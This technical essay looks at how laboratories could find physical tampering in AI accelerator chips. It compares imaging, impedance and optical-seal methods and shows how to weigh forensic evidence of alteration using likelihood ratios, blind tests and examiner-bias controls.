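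### The size of the search

The processor die of an Nvidia H100 has an area of 814 square millimetres. At 10 nanometres (nm) per pixel, an image of one layer contains

(814 × 10¹² nm²) / (100 nm²) ≈ 8.1 × 10¹² pixels,

or about 8 trillion. An SEM that recorded 10 million pixels a second would need a little over nine days, not counting the time to move the sample and refocus. The die has a dozen or more layers of wiring, and the laboratory has to remove each one to see the next. Imaging twelve of them would take nearly four months and, at one byte per pixel, fill about 100 terabytes. Even then, a cut 14 nm wide, like the narrowest one that Tan and colleagues made with a neon beam, would be only one or two pixels across. Halving the width of the pixels would quadruple the time.

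Software has to align the images before it can compare them. Silicon expands by about 2.6 millionths of its length per degree Celsius, so warming a die 28 millimetres wide by one degree widens it by about 73 nm and moves features at one edge seven pixels relative to those at the other. The software therefore aligns the die in small tiles, and every badly aligned tile produces differences unrelated to tampering.

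A coarse search is much faster. A near-infrared camera can map the back of the die at 0.3 micrometres (µm) per pixel, producing 9 billion pixels in 15 minutes at the same rate. The map is sharp enough to show access holes, and the examiner can then image those spots and the security circuits with the SEM. At 10 nm per pixel, the SEM takes 17 minutes per layer to image one square millimetre.

The examiner can also compare each compute block in an AI accelerator with its neighbours, since the chip has more than a hundred with the same layout. The blocks went through the factory and the laboratory together, so this comparison avoids many of the harmless differences found between separate chips. The key storage may not be repeated on the chip, in which case the examiner needs to compare it with a reference unit or the design.

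The design is the most complete reference to compare a chip with, but it belongs to the manufacturer. Bellemare (2024) notes in *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* that makers of commercial secure processors do not publish their designs, and proposes open designs that outsiders could compare with microscope images of the chip. For existing accelerators, the inspector would need the manufacturer to supply at least the layout of the security circuits.

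### Planted changes in four chips

In *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, Puschner, Moos and colleagues tested this kind of comparison in 2023 on chips from four successively smaller generations. One group changed each chip's design files in ten places so that they no longer matched the finished chip, and the other group had to find the differences. In four places, the file showed only filler where the chip had a working logic cell, a small standard block of transistors that performs one function. In the other six, the file showed a different cell from the one on the chip. The 40 changes were spread among 3.4 million cells.

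The searchers milled and etched away the silicon from the back of each chip until they could see the lowest circuit layer, then imaged one to two square millimetres of it in an SEM. Their software checked for vias where there should have been only filler, and compared every other cell with a template for its type. It found all 16 added cells, with 21 false alarms, and 21 of the 24 replaced cells, with 496 false alarms. The three cells it missed were on the smallest process generation. Dust or debris caused 161 of the false alarms.

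In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (2026), Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues reanalysed the same images. Their software located the vias in 50 examples of each cell type and kept only those that appeared in most of the examples, which removed dust and noise from the pattern. It scored the similarity of two patterns as the share of their vias that coincided, so 12 matching vias out of 16 scored 0.75. It flagged a cell if another type fitted it clearly better than the type named in the design file.

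This method found all 24 replaced cells by comparing the positions of the vias, without a trained neural network. Becker, who worked on both studies, had suggested in Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* that machine learning could probably find the three that the earlier study missed.

| Chip generation | Logic cells | Area imaged | Microscope time | Replaced cells found in 2023 | False alarms in 2023 | Replaced cells found in 2026 | False alarms in 2026 |
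|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 2.09 mm² | 34 hours | 6 of 6 | 136 | 6 of 6 | 30 |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 1.85 mm² | 23 hours | 6 of 6 | 6 | 6 of 6 | Over 5,000 |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 1.05 mm² | 53 hours | 6 of 6 | 11 | 6 of 6 | 16 |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 0.96 mm² | 36 hours | 3 of 6 | 343 | 6 of 6 | 91 |

The newer software raised thousands of false alarms on the 65 nm chip because it misclassified bright spots in those images as vias. Dorschel and colleagues recommend using both methods together, since they tend to fail on different images.

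Even if all the changes were equally hard to find, detecting 24 out of 24 would be compatible with a true detection rate as low as 88 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Some changes would be much harder to find. When Dorschel and colleagues compared the cell types, they found pairs that perform different functions but have identical via patterns when viewed from the back. The 28 nm chip had five such pairs, the 90 and 40 nm chips had one each, and the 65 nm chip had none. Sharper images of the same kind would not distinguish these cells. An electron microscope can sometimes reveal the impurities that manufacturers implant in the silicon, and these might distinguish the cells, but imaging a whole die this way would be expensive.

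Designers can avoid the problem by leaving out those cell types. In a 28 nm test design, this increased the area by only 0.013 percent. Dorschel and colleagues expect the problem to be worse in generations below 28 nm, though they had only one 28 nm chip to judge from.

The results also fall far short of the nine-day estimate. At the speed Puschner and colleagues achieved on the 28 nm chip, imaging one layer of an 814-square-millimetre die would take three and a half years. Larger chips produce more false alarms too. If a die had a billion logic cells and the software raised false alarms at the 2026 rate for the 28 nm chip, analysts would have about 62,000 to check. At one minute each, that is roughly six months' work for one person.

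### Why later edits are a different problem

Both studies concern changes made during manufacture. If somebody alters the factory's masks, the stencils that define the circuits, every chip made with them has the same alteration. A laboratory can then destroy one chip to learn about the rest, but a reference unit from the same batch may not help because it has the alteration too. An edit made after the chip left the factory normally exists in only one unit, so reference units are good comparisons, but the laboratory has to destroy the disputed chip.

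The method could also miss the edit. Someone who edits a finished chip usually cuts or joins wires and leaves the logic cells in place, so images of the lowest layer may look normal. The examiner would then have to image the metal layers above, which takes more preparation and creates more chances for dust and uneven polishing to cause false alarms. Milling from the back also destroys any traces of the edit in the silicon there, so the laboratory has to record them first.

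In other respects, a later edit should be easier to find. An access hole is often several micrometres wide and may contain tungsten or gallium, whereas the three cells missed in 2023 differed from the expected ones only in small details. The published detection rates could therefore be too high or too low for later edits. In a fair test, examiners would study a mix of edited, repaired and unaltered finished accelerators without knowing where the edits were.

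### X-ray ptychography

X-rays can show the wiring without the chip being stripped layer by layer. In ptychography, a narrow X-ray beam whose waves are in step illuminates overlapping spots on the sample. A detector records how the X-rays scatter from each spot, and a computer works out a structure that fits all the patterns. Repeating this from many angles gives a three-dimensional image. Because no lens limits the resolution, it can be much finer than a laboratory X-ray microscope's.

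The beam has to come from a synchrotron, a large ring-shaped particle accelerator, so the method is unsuitable for routine inspection. *Three-dimensional imaging of integrated circuits with macro- to nanoscale zoom* (Holler et al., 2019) reports using it on a chip of the 16 nm generation. Imaging a region 40 µm across at a resolution of 18.9 nm took about 60 hours. At that rate, a die the size of an H100's would take about 4,400 years.

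By 2024, researchers at the Swiss Light Source had imaged a chip of the 7 nm generation at a resolution of 4 nm. Their sample was a few micrometres wide, and they collected data on about 14,000 resolution elements per second, each a 4 nm cube. At that rate, imaging a cube of wiring 10 µm on each side, which contains about 16 billion of these elements, would take 13 days.

A ptychography scan leaves the wiring in place, but the laboratory must first thin the chip or cut out a small piece. This makes the method more useful for examining a suspected edit than for finding one. An examiner who has located a filled hole could trace the wires around it in three dimensions and keep the sample for the owner's laboratory to scan again.

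### Impedance fingerprints of the power network

Electrical measurements can cover the whole chip at once, because nearly all its circuits connect to the same power network. This network runs from the voltage regulator through the board, package and solder bumps to the wiring on the die. Its impedance depends mostly on the regulator and the board's capacitors up to a few tens of megahertz, and more on the package and die at higher frequencies.

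The examiner sends a weak sine wave into the network at one frequency after another and measures how much comes back. The impedance is

*Z* = *Z*₀ (1 + *S*₁₁) / (1 − *S*₁₁),

where *Z*₀ is the impedance of the measuring cable, usually 50 ohms, and *S*₁₁ is the reflected wave divided by the one sent in. The resulting curve has peaks and dips at the network's resonances. A simple resonance lies at

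*f* = 1 / (2π√(*LC*)),

where *L* is the inductance and *C* the capacitance. Cutting a wire or adding metal changes one or both of these values and so moves the resonance. If *C* falls by 1 percent, *f* rises by about 0.5 percent.

A small edit hardly changes *C* on a large die. Suppose an accelerator's on-die power network has a capacitance of one microfarad, and an edit removes a 10 µm wire, whose capacitance was estimated earlier at 2 femtofarads. The network's capacitance falls by two parts in a billion. A temperature change that altered it by 0.1 percent would have an effect 500,000 times larger.

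This estimate treats the die as one capacitor, but at high frequencies a probe can be more sensitive to a small part of the network. Zhu, Shan and colleagues (2022) report in *PDNPulse* that they could detect as little as 1.8 femtofarads of added capacitance on circuit boards. They excluded changes made only inside a chip, so their result does not contradict the estimate.

An accelerator's supply impedance is also hard to measure from the reflected wave because it is so low, often around a thousandth of an ohm. With a 50-ohm cable, a rise from 1 to 1.1 milliohms changes *S*₁₁ by only about four millionths. Zhu and colleagues avoid this problem by using two connections, sending a wave past the network from one and measuring how much reaches the other. The transmitted part is nearly proportional to the impedance, so the same rise changes it by about 10 percent.

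One method compares a board with several genuine ones and allows for ordinary variation in manufacturing and component supply. It could help find a foreign part on an accelerator board. Its developers state that it is not designed to identify what caused a difference or whether there was malicious intent.

### Temperature, ageing and differences between units

Saadat Safa and colleagues measured the variation among 22 genuine microcontrollers of two types. They recorded the reflected signal at 5,000 frequencies between 1 megahertz and 1 gigahertz. For each type, they averaged the results and drew a band extending three standard deviations above and below the average. They then aged one chip of each type by running it at 5.5 volts instead of 3.3 volts for 216 hours.

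Both aged chips fell outside the band, one mainly between 60 and 120 megahertz and the other between 70 and 130. Switching on an unaged chip had changed the signal strongly at about the same frequencies, which suggests the differences came from the die. Another chip, which the researchers broke by applying 6 volts, differed over a wider range, mostly at lower frequencies. Wear and electrical damage can therefore each give a chip an abnormal fingerprint without any tampering. The study included no opened or edited chips.

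Even a known-good chip may give readings outside the band at some frequencies. If the variation followed a normal distribution, about 0.27 percent of readings would fall outside three standard deviations, or 13 to 14 of the 5,000. Neighbouring frequencies tend to behave alike, so these readings could form a cluster that looks like a real difference. The examiner should choose the frequencies and the threshold before measuring the suspect chip, and test them on known-good chips that were not used to set the band.

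The chip also has to be in the same condition for each measurement. Saadat Safa and colleagues reloaded the same firmware, because firmware can alter the impedance, and waited an hour after ageing for the temperature to settle. They ran no instructions during the measurement, because impedance fluctuates while a chip is running them. An accelerator that no longer starts cannot meet these conditions. Its fingerprint may still show that the board or package has changed, but a short circuit in the die can hide smaller differences.

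### Sensing neighbouring dies from inside the package

Monfared, Safa and Tajik (2025), in *ChipletQuake*, put the measuring circuits inside the package. They used a programmable AMD chip with three logic dies and high-bandwidth memory on a shared interposer, a layout similar to that of many data-centre accelerators. On one die they set up 32 blocks, each with a circuit that draws current in pulses and a sensor that measures the resulting changes in voltage. The sensor times a signal, which travels more slowly when the voltage drops. The dies share a power network, so a change in one die or in the interposer slightly alters the readings on another.

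The researchers compared sets of 500 or 1,000 measurements with stored ones. They could tell a design that used 129 connections through the interposer from one that used 133, and they detected a rerouted circuit on the most distant die. They also detected a small malicious circuit added to an encryption design on a neighbouring die. Such a circuit does not have to be active for the method to work. When they measured the unaltered encryption design again, the difference stayed below their threshold.

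For this comparison they used Welch's *t*-test,

*t* = (*m*₁ − *m*₂) / √(*s*₁²/*n*₁ + *s*₂²/*n*₂),

where *m* is the average of each set, *s* its standard deviation and *n* the number of measurements. They counted a *t* above 4.5 or below −4.5 as a difference. With 500 measurements in each set and equal spread, this corresponds to a shift of 0.28 standard deviations. With 50,000, it would be only 0.028. If the examiner takes enough measurements, almost any lasting shift will pass the threshold, including one caused by a slightly warmer room.

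Monfared and colleagues reported no tests at different temperatures, on aged chips or across several units. They simulated tampering by reprogramming the same device, without physically altering the silicon. Their experiments show that the sensors can detect small circuit changes under stable conditions, but do not establish a false-alarm rate for chips returned after years of service.

On an accelerator with fixed circuits, the manufacturer would have to build in the sensors and record their readings before sale. To stop an owner from replaying an old result, the inspector could choose a random combination of frequencies, pulse circuits and sensors for each check, but this would require earlier readings for every combination the inspector might choose. The die with the sensors also has to work, so the method can't be used on many failed accelerators.

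Power measurements on a running chip also need normal measurements for comparison. Thummala, Winton and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale*, trained a neural network on normal power traces from a microcontroller. It flagged 93.2 percent of traces from altered firmware and falsely flagged 1 percent of normal traces. All the traces came from one physically unaltered chip in a single session, so the results don't show whether the method can detect physical edits or how well it handles variation between chips. The method also missed a hidden command that did not run during the test, and it could likewise miss a physical edit that affects only an unused circuit.

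### RAPTOR and recorded optical patterns

Manufacturers can also put a random pattern on a package and photograph it, so that inspectors can later check whether anyone has disturbed it. In *Authentication through residual attention-based processing of tampered optical responses*, Wilson, Chen and colleagues (2024) at Purdue University made such patterns from 75 nm gold particles, which scatter at random as a drop of liquid containing them dries. The particles appear as bright spots under dark-field lighting, and copying the positions and apparent sizes of so many spots would be extremely difficult.

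The software calculates the distance between every pair of particles,

*D*ᵢⱼ = |**r**ᵢ − **r**ⱼ|,

where **r** is a particle's position. Turning or shifting the photograph does not change these distances. A tear in the surface increases the distances across it, but someone who fills the gap with new particles can restore the average distance to a normal value. The software therefore has to work out which particles in the new photograph correspond to those in the old one. RAPTOR, the neural network that Wilson and colleagues developed, does this partly from the particles' sizes and then compares the distances among the 56 largest.

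The network has to distinguish tampering from natural degradation because both can move the particles. In the tests, it classified 97.6 percent of patterns correctly. A simpler method, based on the average distance from each particle to its nearest counterpart, classified 91.2 percent correctly. Two other distance measures achieved 54.9 and 58.2 percent.

Wilson and colleagues used 40 real photographs to develop the software that locates the particles, but they tested tampering detection on computer-generated patterns with simulated tampering and degradation. They simulated natural degradation by moving each particle at random, typically by about 5 percent of the image's width. They chose this value to be harsh and did not measure aged packages. For tampering, they varied the size of the movements and added tears, which they could fill with new particles. They reported each method's highest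 validation accuracy, which may be higher than its accuracy on new patterns.

Real ageing may not resemble the simulation. As a package warms and cools, resin can swell or crack and move a group of particles in the same direction, much as a tear does. A network trained on independent random movements might wrongly classify this as tampering. Before anyone used RAPTOR in inspections, they would need to test it on packages that had aged in servers and on others that technicians had opened and repaired.

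On an accelerator, the pattern would have to lie where an intruder could not avoid disturbing it, for instance across the joint between the lid and the substrate. A lawful repair would disturb it too. A torn pattern would therefore show that someone had opened the joint between the dates of two photographs, but the examiner would still have to establish why.

### Which comparisons work on a dead chip

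| Method | Does the chip have to work? | What the examiner compares it with | Effect on the chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrared map of the back | No | Earlier map or reference unit | None if the back is exposed; otherwise the lid has to come off |
| SEM images of the circuits | No | Design or reference unit | Destroys it |
| Ptychography | No | Design or reference unit | Requires thinning or cutting |
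| Impedance measured from outside | Not for the board and package; yes for a normal reading of the die | Earlier reading or reference units | None if the contacts are accessible |
| Sensors inside the package | Yes, at least the die with the sensors | Earlier readings of the same chip | None |
| Power use while running | Yes | Earlier readings or reference units | None |
| Random optical pattern | No | Earlier photograph of the same pattern | None |

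For a chip returned as dead, the examiner therefore depends mainly on images. If only part of the chip has failed, electrical readings are worth taking before any destructive work, though the fault itself will probably change them.

### Records to make before deployment

An earlier measurement of the same chip removes most of the uncertainty about how much sound chips differ. Suppose some electrical property varies among them with a standard deviation of 2 percent, and the measuring error is 0.1 percent. Compared with other chips, a returned chip would have to differ by about 6 percent to stand out at three standard deviations. Compared with its own earlier reading, it would have to differ by only

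3 × √2 × 0.1 ≈ 0.4 percent.

Ageing reduces this advantage. The inspector can correct for ageing by remeasuring several chips from the same servers and subtracting their average drift, if those chips also have earlier readings.

For every governed chip, the manufacturer or inspector should record the electronic serial number, the printed markings, the design revision and the batch codes of the memory. Photographs should show the board, the edge of the package and any optical pattern. A short X-ray scan would record the solder balls and larger components. Inspectors can compare a returned chip with these records even if it no longer works.

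An infrared map and a thickness map of the die's back would be especially useful because they can show whether a pit or hole existed before sale. On a lidded accelerator, the factory has to make them before it attaches the lid. At 9 gigabytes each, infrared maps for 100,000 chips would take up about 900 terabytes, which a manufacturer could manage. If money is short, the infrared and thickness maps should take priority over impedance fingerprints, which require tightly controlled conditions and have not yet revealed a physical edit inside an accelerator.

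If the scheme includes electrical readings, the record must include the temperature, voltage, firmware version, measuring points and instrument calibration. Estimating the measurement error requires several repeated readings. Examiners should keep the raw data as well as the result, because better software may become available. Dorschel and colleagues found the three missed cells in images several years old.

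Some material is too expensive to collect for every chip. The manufacturer could instead deposit the layout of the security circuits and a list of the engineering samples it has edited with a body that both sides trust. It should also set aside reference units from each production batch, keeping some sealed and running others in ordinary servers.

The owner should not hold the only copy of the baseline records, since altered records could make an altered chip look normal. Each party can keep a dated, digitally signed copy. After a permitted repair, an inspector needs to examine the chip and add a new record without deleting the old one. Otherwise the repair will show up as a difference in the next comparison, and nobody will be able to tell whether the workshop changed anything else.

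A factory map of the relidded accelerator's die would have helped to determine the origin of the two filled holes above its key storage. If the map had shown the holes, the inspector would have known that they dated from before the first sale. Smooth silicon there would have let the inspector rule out an unrecorded edit by the manufacturer before shipment and concentrate on the people who had held the chip since.

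## How confident a finding of tampering can be

If the factory map of the relidded accelerator shows smooth silicon where the two filled holes now are, the laboratory knows that somebody made the holes after the map was recorded, but it knows much less about why. Reporting only "tampering found" would imply equal confidence about the act and the motive.

### Four conclusions about one mark

An examiner who finds a suspicious mark may want to draw four conclusions, and each needs different evidence.

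| Conclusion | Evidence needed | Evidence in the relidded accelerator |
|---|---|---|
| The feature is present | Repeatable images or measurements, and proof that the laboratory did not cause it | Two filled holes and a scratched pad, with dried paste in the scratch |
| A particular tool made it | Shape, composition and damage around it, compared with control cuts | Rectangular holes, gallium, 20 nanometres of disordered silicon |
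| Someone altered the chip after manufacture | Earlier maps, reference units, the maker's edit records, custody records | Smooth silicon on the factory map, no recorded edit |
| The alteration was meant to defeat a safeguard | Messages, purchase orders, witnesses, later use of the chip | The position of the contact, between the key storage and the encryption circuit |

Each conclusion in the table assumes that those above it are true, so confidence falls with each row. Suppose an examiner is 99 percent sure that the holes exist. If they do, the examiner is 95 percent sure that an ion beam made them. If that is also true, the examiner is 90 percent sure that it happened after manufacture and, if it did, 60 percent sure of the purpose. The chance that the whole account is right is 0.99 × 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.60, or about 51 percent.

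The Forensic Science Regulator's guidance for England and Wales, *Forensic science activities* (2026), similarly separates questions about where a trace came from, what activity left it, and whether anyone committed an offence. For example, an expert may give evidence of a wound but not infer a "wounding" in the legal sense. Likewise, a laboratory can report that someone cut a wire, but an inspector or a court has to decide whether the cut counts as circumventing a security mechanism.

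Establishing intent usually requires records or witnesses, because people can make the same alteration for different reasons. Someone might disconnect a tamper sensor to read a key or to stop a faulty sensor from shutting down a server every night, and the cut would look the same under a microscope. In the French card case, the forger told the police why the copper track was scratched. Some legal definitions also depend on what a person knew. US defense procurement rules, quoted by the trade publication I-Connect007, define a counterfeit part partly by whether someone "knowingly" mismarked or misidentified it.

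Physical evidence shows purpose most clearly when an alteration has only one plausible use, like the chip added to the card that accepted any PIN. A needle contact on a wire that carries a key is almost as clear, but a laboratory hired to make the contact may not have known whose chip it was.

### The likelihood ratio

Forensic scientists express the strength of a finding as a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the finding is if one explanation is true than if another is true:

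*LR* = P(*E* | *H*₁) / P(*E* | *H*₂).

*E* is the finding, *H*₁ and *H*₂ are the two explanations, and the vertical bar means "if". A ratio of 1 means the finding does not help choose between the explanations. In a guideline dating from 2015, the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes (ENFSI, 2024) recommends this measure for every forensic discipline.

The ratio changes the odds of an explanation, which are its probability divided by the probability that it is false:

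odds after the finding = odds before the finding × *LR*.

In this invented example, 1 in 1,000 returned chips has been altered. A trace appears in 90 percent of altered chips and 1 percent of the others, so its likelihood ratio is 90. Among 100,000 returned chips, the trace would appear in 90 of the 100 altered chips and 999 of the 99,900 others, so a chip with the trace has only about an 8 percent probability of having been altered. A second, independent finding appears in 50 percent of altered chips and 0.5 percent of the others, so its likelihood ratio is 100. Both findings would appear together in 45 altered chips and about 5 others, which raises the probability to about 90 percent.

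| | Altered | Not altered | Share altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| All returned chips | 100 | 99,900 | 0.1% |
| Chips with the trace | 90 | 999 | 8% |
| Chips with both findings | 45 | 5 | 90% |

Finding this trace in 90 percent of altered chips does not mean that a chip with the trace is 90 percent likely to be altered. It is easy to confuse the two, a mistake lawyers call the prosecutor's fallacy. An inspector who made it here would accuse eleven innocent owners for every guilty one.

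The laboratory can estimate the likelihood ratio, but it has no special knowledge of the starting odds. *Providing a Forensic Expert Opinion on the “Degree of Force”* makes this point about pathologists, because the starting odds depend on all the other information in the case, which is outside their field. In a chip inspection, the inspector should supply the starting odds, which greatly affect the result. If an accelerator burned days after it was selected for inspection, the inspector might start at a 10 percent probability of tampering instead of 0.1 percent, and the first trace alone would then raise it to 91 percent.

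Statisticians disagree about whether an expert should report a likelihood ratio at all. Lund and Iyer argued that the theory behind it applies to a person's own decisions and does not justify passing one person's ratio to someone else who has to decide. Aitken, Nordgaard and colleagues (2018) disputed this in *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence*. For inspections, the objection is a good reason to publish the two probabilities and their basis along with the ratio. An owner's expert who has seen more repaired chips can then replace the 1 percent with their own figure and recalculate.

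### Choosing which explanations to compare

A likelihood ratio compares only two explanations, and both may be false. New adhesive under a lid might be a thousand times more probable if somebody opened the package than if nobody did. But an attacker and a repair workshop would both leave new adhesive, so the ratio between attack and repair could be close to 1. If the laboratory reports only the first ratio, its finding is accurate but addresses only whether somebody opened the package, which the owner may not dispute.

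ENFSI's guideline warns about this with a DNA case in which everyone agreed on whose DNA was on a suspect's hands but not on how it got there. A very large ratio for the source of the DNA would be irrelevant, but a court could mistake it for strong evidence of the alleged act. The guideline does not accept a lack of data as a reason for switching to the easier question. An examiner with no figures for how often workshops scratch silicon should therefore say so, rather than settle for proving that somebody removed the lid.

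The guideline also asks examiners to settle on the competing explanations before the examination and write down what they would expect to find under each, with rough probabilities. In one of its examples, someone breaks a double-glazed window, and the examiner expects many fragments from both panes on that person's clothes but finds only two, from one pane; the missing fragments count as evidence too. Likewise, if a laboratory expected an attacker's blade to cut the adhesive on all four sides of a lid and finds cuts on only one, it should not change its theory to a one-sided entry without saying so.

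Some owners will refuse to explain a chip's condition. When the accused gives no explanation, the Forensic Science Regulator advises experts to propose a reasonable innocent one themselves, state that it did not come from the accused, and offer to revise the result if the accused provides another. It also advises against writing that findings are "consistent with" the accusation when there is no alternative explanation to compare, because the findings may be just as consistent with innocence.

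### Two traces of the same delidding

The calculation with two findings worked because they were independent. In general, the probability of finding both *A* and *B* under an explanation *H* is

P(*A* and *B* | *H*) = P(*A* | *H*) × P(*B* | *A*, *H*).

The last term is the probability of *B* in chips that already have *A*. Suppose *A* is cut adhesive under the lid and *B* is replaced thermal material, and each has a ratio of 90 on its own. Almost everyone who removes a lid also replaces the thermal material, so multiplying the two ratios to get 8,100, and a probability of alteration of 89 percent, overstates the evidence. If 95 percent of altered chips with cut adhesive have new thermal material, and so do 90 percent of unaltered chips with cut adhesive, the second trace has a ratio of 0.95/0.90, or 1.06, and raises the probability of alteration only from 8.3 to 8.7 percent.

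Several findings add less evidence of tampering than their number suggests if they share a cause. Two instruments may detect the same gap under a lid, for example, or one legitimate process may cause several defects. I-Connect007 describes an investigation of suspect memory chips that used seven approaches, including X-rays, acoustic microscopy and talks with the manufacturer. None was conclusive on its own. Some of the defects could have come from pre-tinning, a legitimate process of coating contacts with solder, which the customer's programme required for parts stored for more than three years.

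Evidence from different sources is safer to combine than evidence from one source. A filled hole in a die may be an old edit by the manufacturer, and an invoice for ion-beam work may refer to another chip, but one being true does not make the other more likely.

### What a clean result is worth

Suppose the starting probability of alteration is 10 percent, and a search finds 60 percent of alterations and raises false alarms on 1 percent of unaltered chips. If the search finds nothing, the remaining probability is

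(0.10 × 0.40) / (0.10 × 0.40 + 0.90 × 0.99) ≈ 4.3 percent.

The search has reduced the probability of tampering by a little more than half. To bring it below 1 percent, the search would have to detect about 91 percent of alterations. Repeating the search would help little if it missed the same kinds of alteration each time. A different method that can detect half of the alterations the first one misses, with the same false-alarm rate, would reduce the probability to about 2 percent if it also found nothing.

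The 60 percent figure is invented, and nobody has published a real one for accelerators. The detection rates reported by Puschner and colleagues can't be used instead, because they are for differences between a chip and its design files, not edits made after sale. The laboratory should at least list the areas it examined and the smallest alteration it could have seen there. The Forensic Science Regulator treats "I found none of the material" as a fact, but not necessarily "none of the material was present".

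### Burnt and missing parts

If a burn destroyed the area containing half of the alterations the search could have found, the detection rate drops from 60 to 30 percent. A clean result then leaves a 7 percent probability of tampering instead of 4 percent. The report should give the size and position of the destroyed area, because otherwise it would read "no alteration found" in both cases.

ENFSI also counts the absence of a result as a finding, so the examiner can ask how often a burn over the key storage would occur in altered chips and in unaltered ones. If the figures were 5 percent and 0.5 percent, the likelihood ratio would be 10. But nobody has measured either figure, and the ratio would be lower on a board where a common regulator fault sends current through that part of the die.

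When a memory stack or the whole processor die is missing, there may be nothing to examine. The Forensic Science Regulator notes that an examiner who receives only part of the material may have a biased sample. If the owner chose which pieces to send, clean pieces are weak evidence that the rest are clean. Governance rules could make failure to return a complete chip a breach in itself, so that the laboratory would not have to infer tampering from an empty package. The inspector could establish the breach by counting parts.

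### Why returned chips may not represent those in use

Estimates of how common tampering is can be too high or too low if they rely on chips returned as failed, because those chips differ from the ones still in use. Suppose someone has altered 100 of an owner's 100,000 accelerators, or 0.1 percent. In one year, 5 percent of the unaltered chips fail, but 20 percent of the altered ones do, because the tampering damaged them. The returns then contain 20 altered chips and 4,995 others, so the altered share is 0.4 percent, four times the true figure. If the owner holds back the altered chips, the returns contain none. Altered chips that keep working also stay out of the returns.

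Selection also affects the likelihood ratio, because owners are more likely to have repaired a chip that later failed than one that never gave trouble. If cut adhesive appears in 90 percent of tampered chips, and among chips that were not tampered with it appears in 5 percent of failed ones and 1 percent of working ones, its likelihood ratio for a failed chip is 18. A laboratory that used working chips for comparison would calculate 90, overstating the evidence by a factor of five.

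To learn how common alteration is among chips in use, an inspector also has to examine a random sample of working chips. The laboratory needs a separate collection of failed chips with known repair histories as well. For the first few years of any scheme, these failed chips would probably come from manufacturers and cooperative owners, who may repair their equipment more carefully than others.

### Blind tests and error rates

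Small collections of reference chips cannot support large likelihood ratios. If a trace appears in 90 percent of altered chips and in none of 30 unaltered ones, the likelihood ratio could still be as low as 9, at 95 percent confidence. Supporting a ratio of 90 would take about 300 unaltered chips, none with the trace.

Laboratory mistakes also limit the ratio. If mix-ups or contamination cause the laboratory to find gallium falsely in one sample in 500, a finding of gallium cannot have a ratio above 500, however rare gallium is in unaltered chips.

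The US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) examined such error rates in forensic methods that compare features, such as fingerprints and marks on bullets. Its 2016 report concluded that where a method relies on an examiner's judgement, the only valid measure of accuracy is a "black-box" study, in which many examiners judge samples whose true origin the organisers know, and the organisers count the errors. The report cites an FBI review in which DNA tests showed that 11 percent of hairs that had matched under the microscope came from different people.

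In an addendum, PCAST (2017) rejected some forensic organisations' claim that experience, training and accreditation could establish a method's reliability. The council wrote that these are valuable but cannot replace a test, and that a test shows reliability only for the kinds of problem it contained. It also found that some firearms studies underestimated false positives and inconclusive results more than a hundredfold because the correct gun was always among the choices.

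No one appears to have published a blind test of how well laboratories distinguish tampering from wear, accident and repair in returned chips. The closest work concerns counterfeits. Richman described a trial that covered eleven types of part, five of which were tested by standard methods, and later published data with colleagues that came from a single laboratory. Even basic skills have little outside checking. *EPTIS's Visual Inspection of electronic components (stereo microscopy)*, an entry in a register of laboratory tests last revised in 2024, records that a German laboratory had found no proficiency test for this work and was looking for partners worldwide.

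A suitable test would mix worn, burnt, repaired and attacked accelerators, and examiners would not know how many of each to expect. It would be expensive. If laboratories detect 60 percent of alterations and want to show that their positive findings have a likelihood ratio of at least 100, they would need to examine about 500 unaltered chips without a false alarm. At three working days per chip, one person would need more than six years, though several laboratories could share the work and most of the chips could be scrap.

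Examiners could also use the results to interpret inconclusive findings. *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons* explains that every type of decision, including "inconclusive", has its own likelihood ratio. The table illustrates this with invented results for 100 altered and 500 unaltered chips.

| Laboratory's finding | Altered chips | Unaltered chips | Likelihood ratio | Probability of alteration, starting from 10% |
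|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 60 | 5 | 60 | 87% |
| Inconclusive | 30 | 95 | 1.6 | 15% |
| Not supported | 10 | 400 | 0.125 | 1.4% |

In this example, an inconclusive finding slightly increases the suspicion of tampering, because examiners are unsure more often about altered chips than about unaltered ones. With other results, an inconclusive finding could reduce the suspicion.

Examiners may work more carefully when they know they are being tested. According to *PCAST recommends more forensic science (2016)*, the council wanted the FBI's laboratory to include blind tests in its ordinary casework. An inspector could do this by submitting a chip of known history under an invented owner's name. The Forensic Science Regulator also prefers blind tests but accepts that they are difficult to run. It ranks comparisons between laboratories second and review by a colleague last.

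### Examiner bias

After a terrorist bombing in Spain, the FBI linked a fingerprint to the wrong person, whom the authorities then detained. According to PCAST, an international committee found that confirmation bias, the tendency to confirm an existing suspicion, had contributed to the mistake. A scratch on a die is at least as open to interpretation as a fingerprint. An analyst who has heard that the owner smuggles chips may take the scratch for a tool mark left by tampering, while another would attribute it to careless cleaning.

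The Forensic Science Regulator recommends giving experts only the information their task requires. The laboratory can easily withhold the suspicion of smuggling, but the examiner needs a workshop's invoice to judge the repair explanation, and seeing it may make an ambiguous cut look like repair. One analyst can therefore describe and measure the marks before anyone opens the invoice or the temperature log, and a second can then combine those findings with the records. The laboratory can also give the first analyst several coded chips at once, some sound and some repaired, without revealing which is under investigation.

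Writing down the expected findings beforehand also protects against bias. If the laboratory forgot to do this, ENFSI suggests asking a colleague who has not seen the results to do it.

### Manufacturers as examiners

The manufacturer has the design, the reference units and the repair history, and no outside laboratory can match its knowledge of the chip. But it also has an interest in the outcome. It may prefer to blame the customer for a defect that the warranty would otherwise cover, or to attribute an attack to wear because admitting the attack would expose a weakness in its product. It may also not want to accuse a large customer.

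Industry figures come partly from such judgements. Olney used manufacturers' analyses to rank the causes of customer-induced failures, and placed purchases from unauthorised sellers above electrical damage, excessive temperature and improper mounting or use. Slides by the consultancies Dangelmayer Assoc. & Semitracks (2010) mention "finger pointing" over who is responsible for electrical overstress. The neutral label EIPD avoids this dispute at the first stage of an examination, but somebody eventually has to name a cause.

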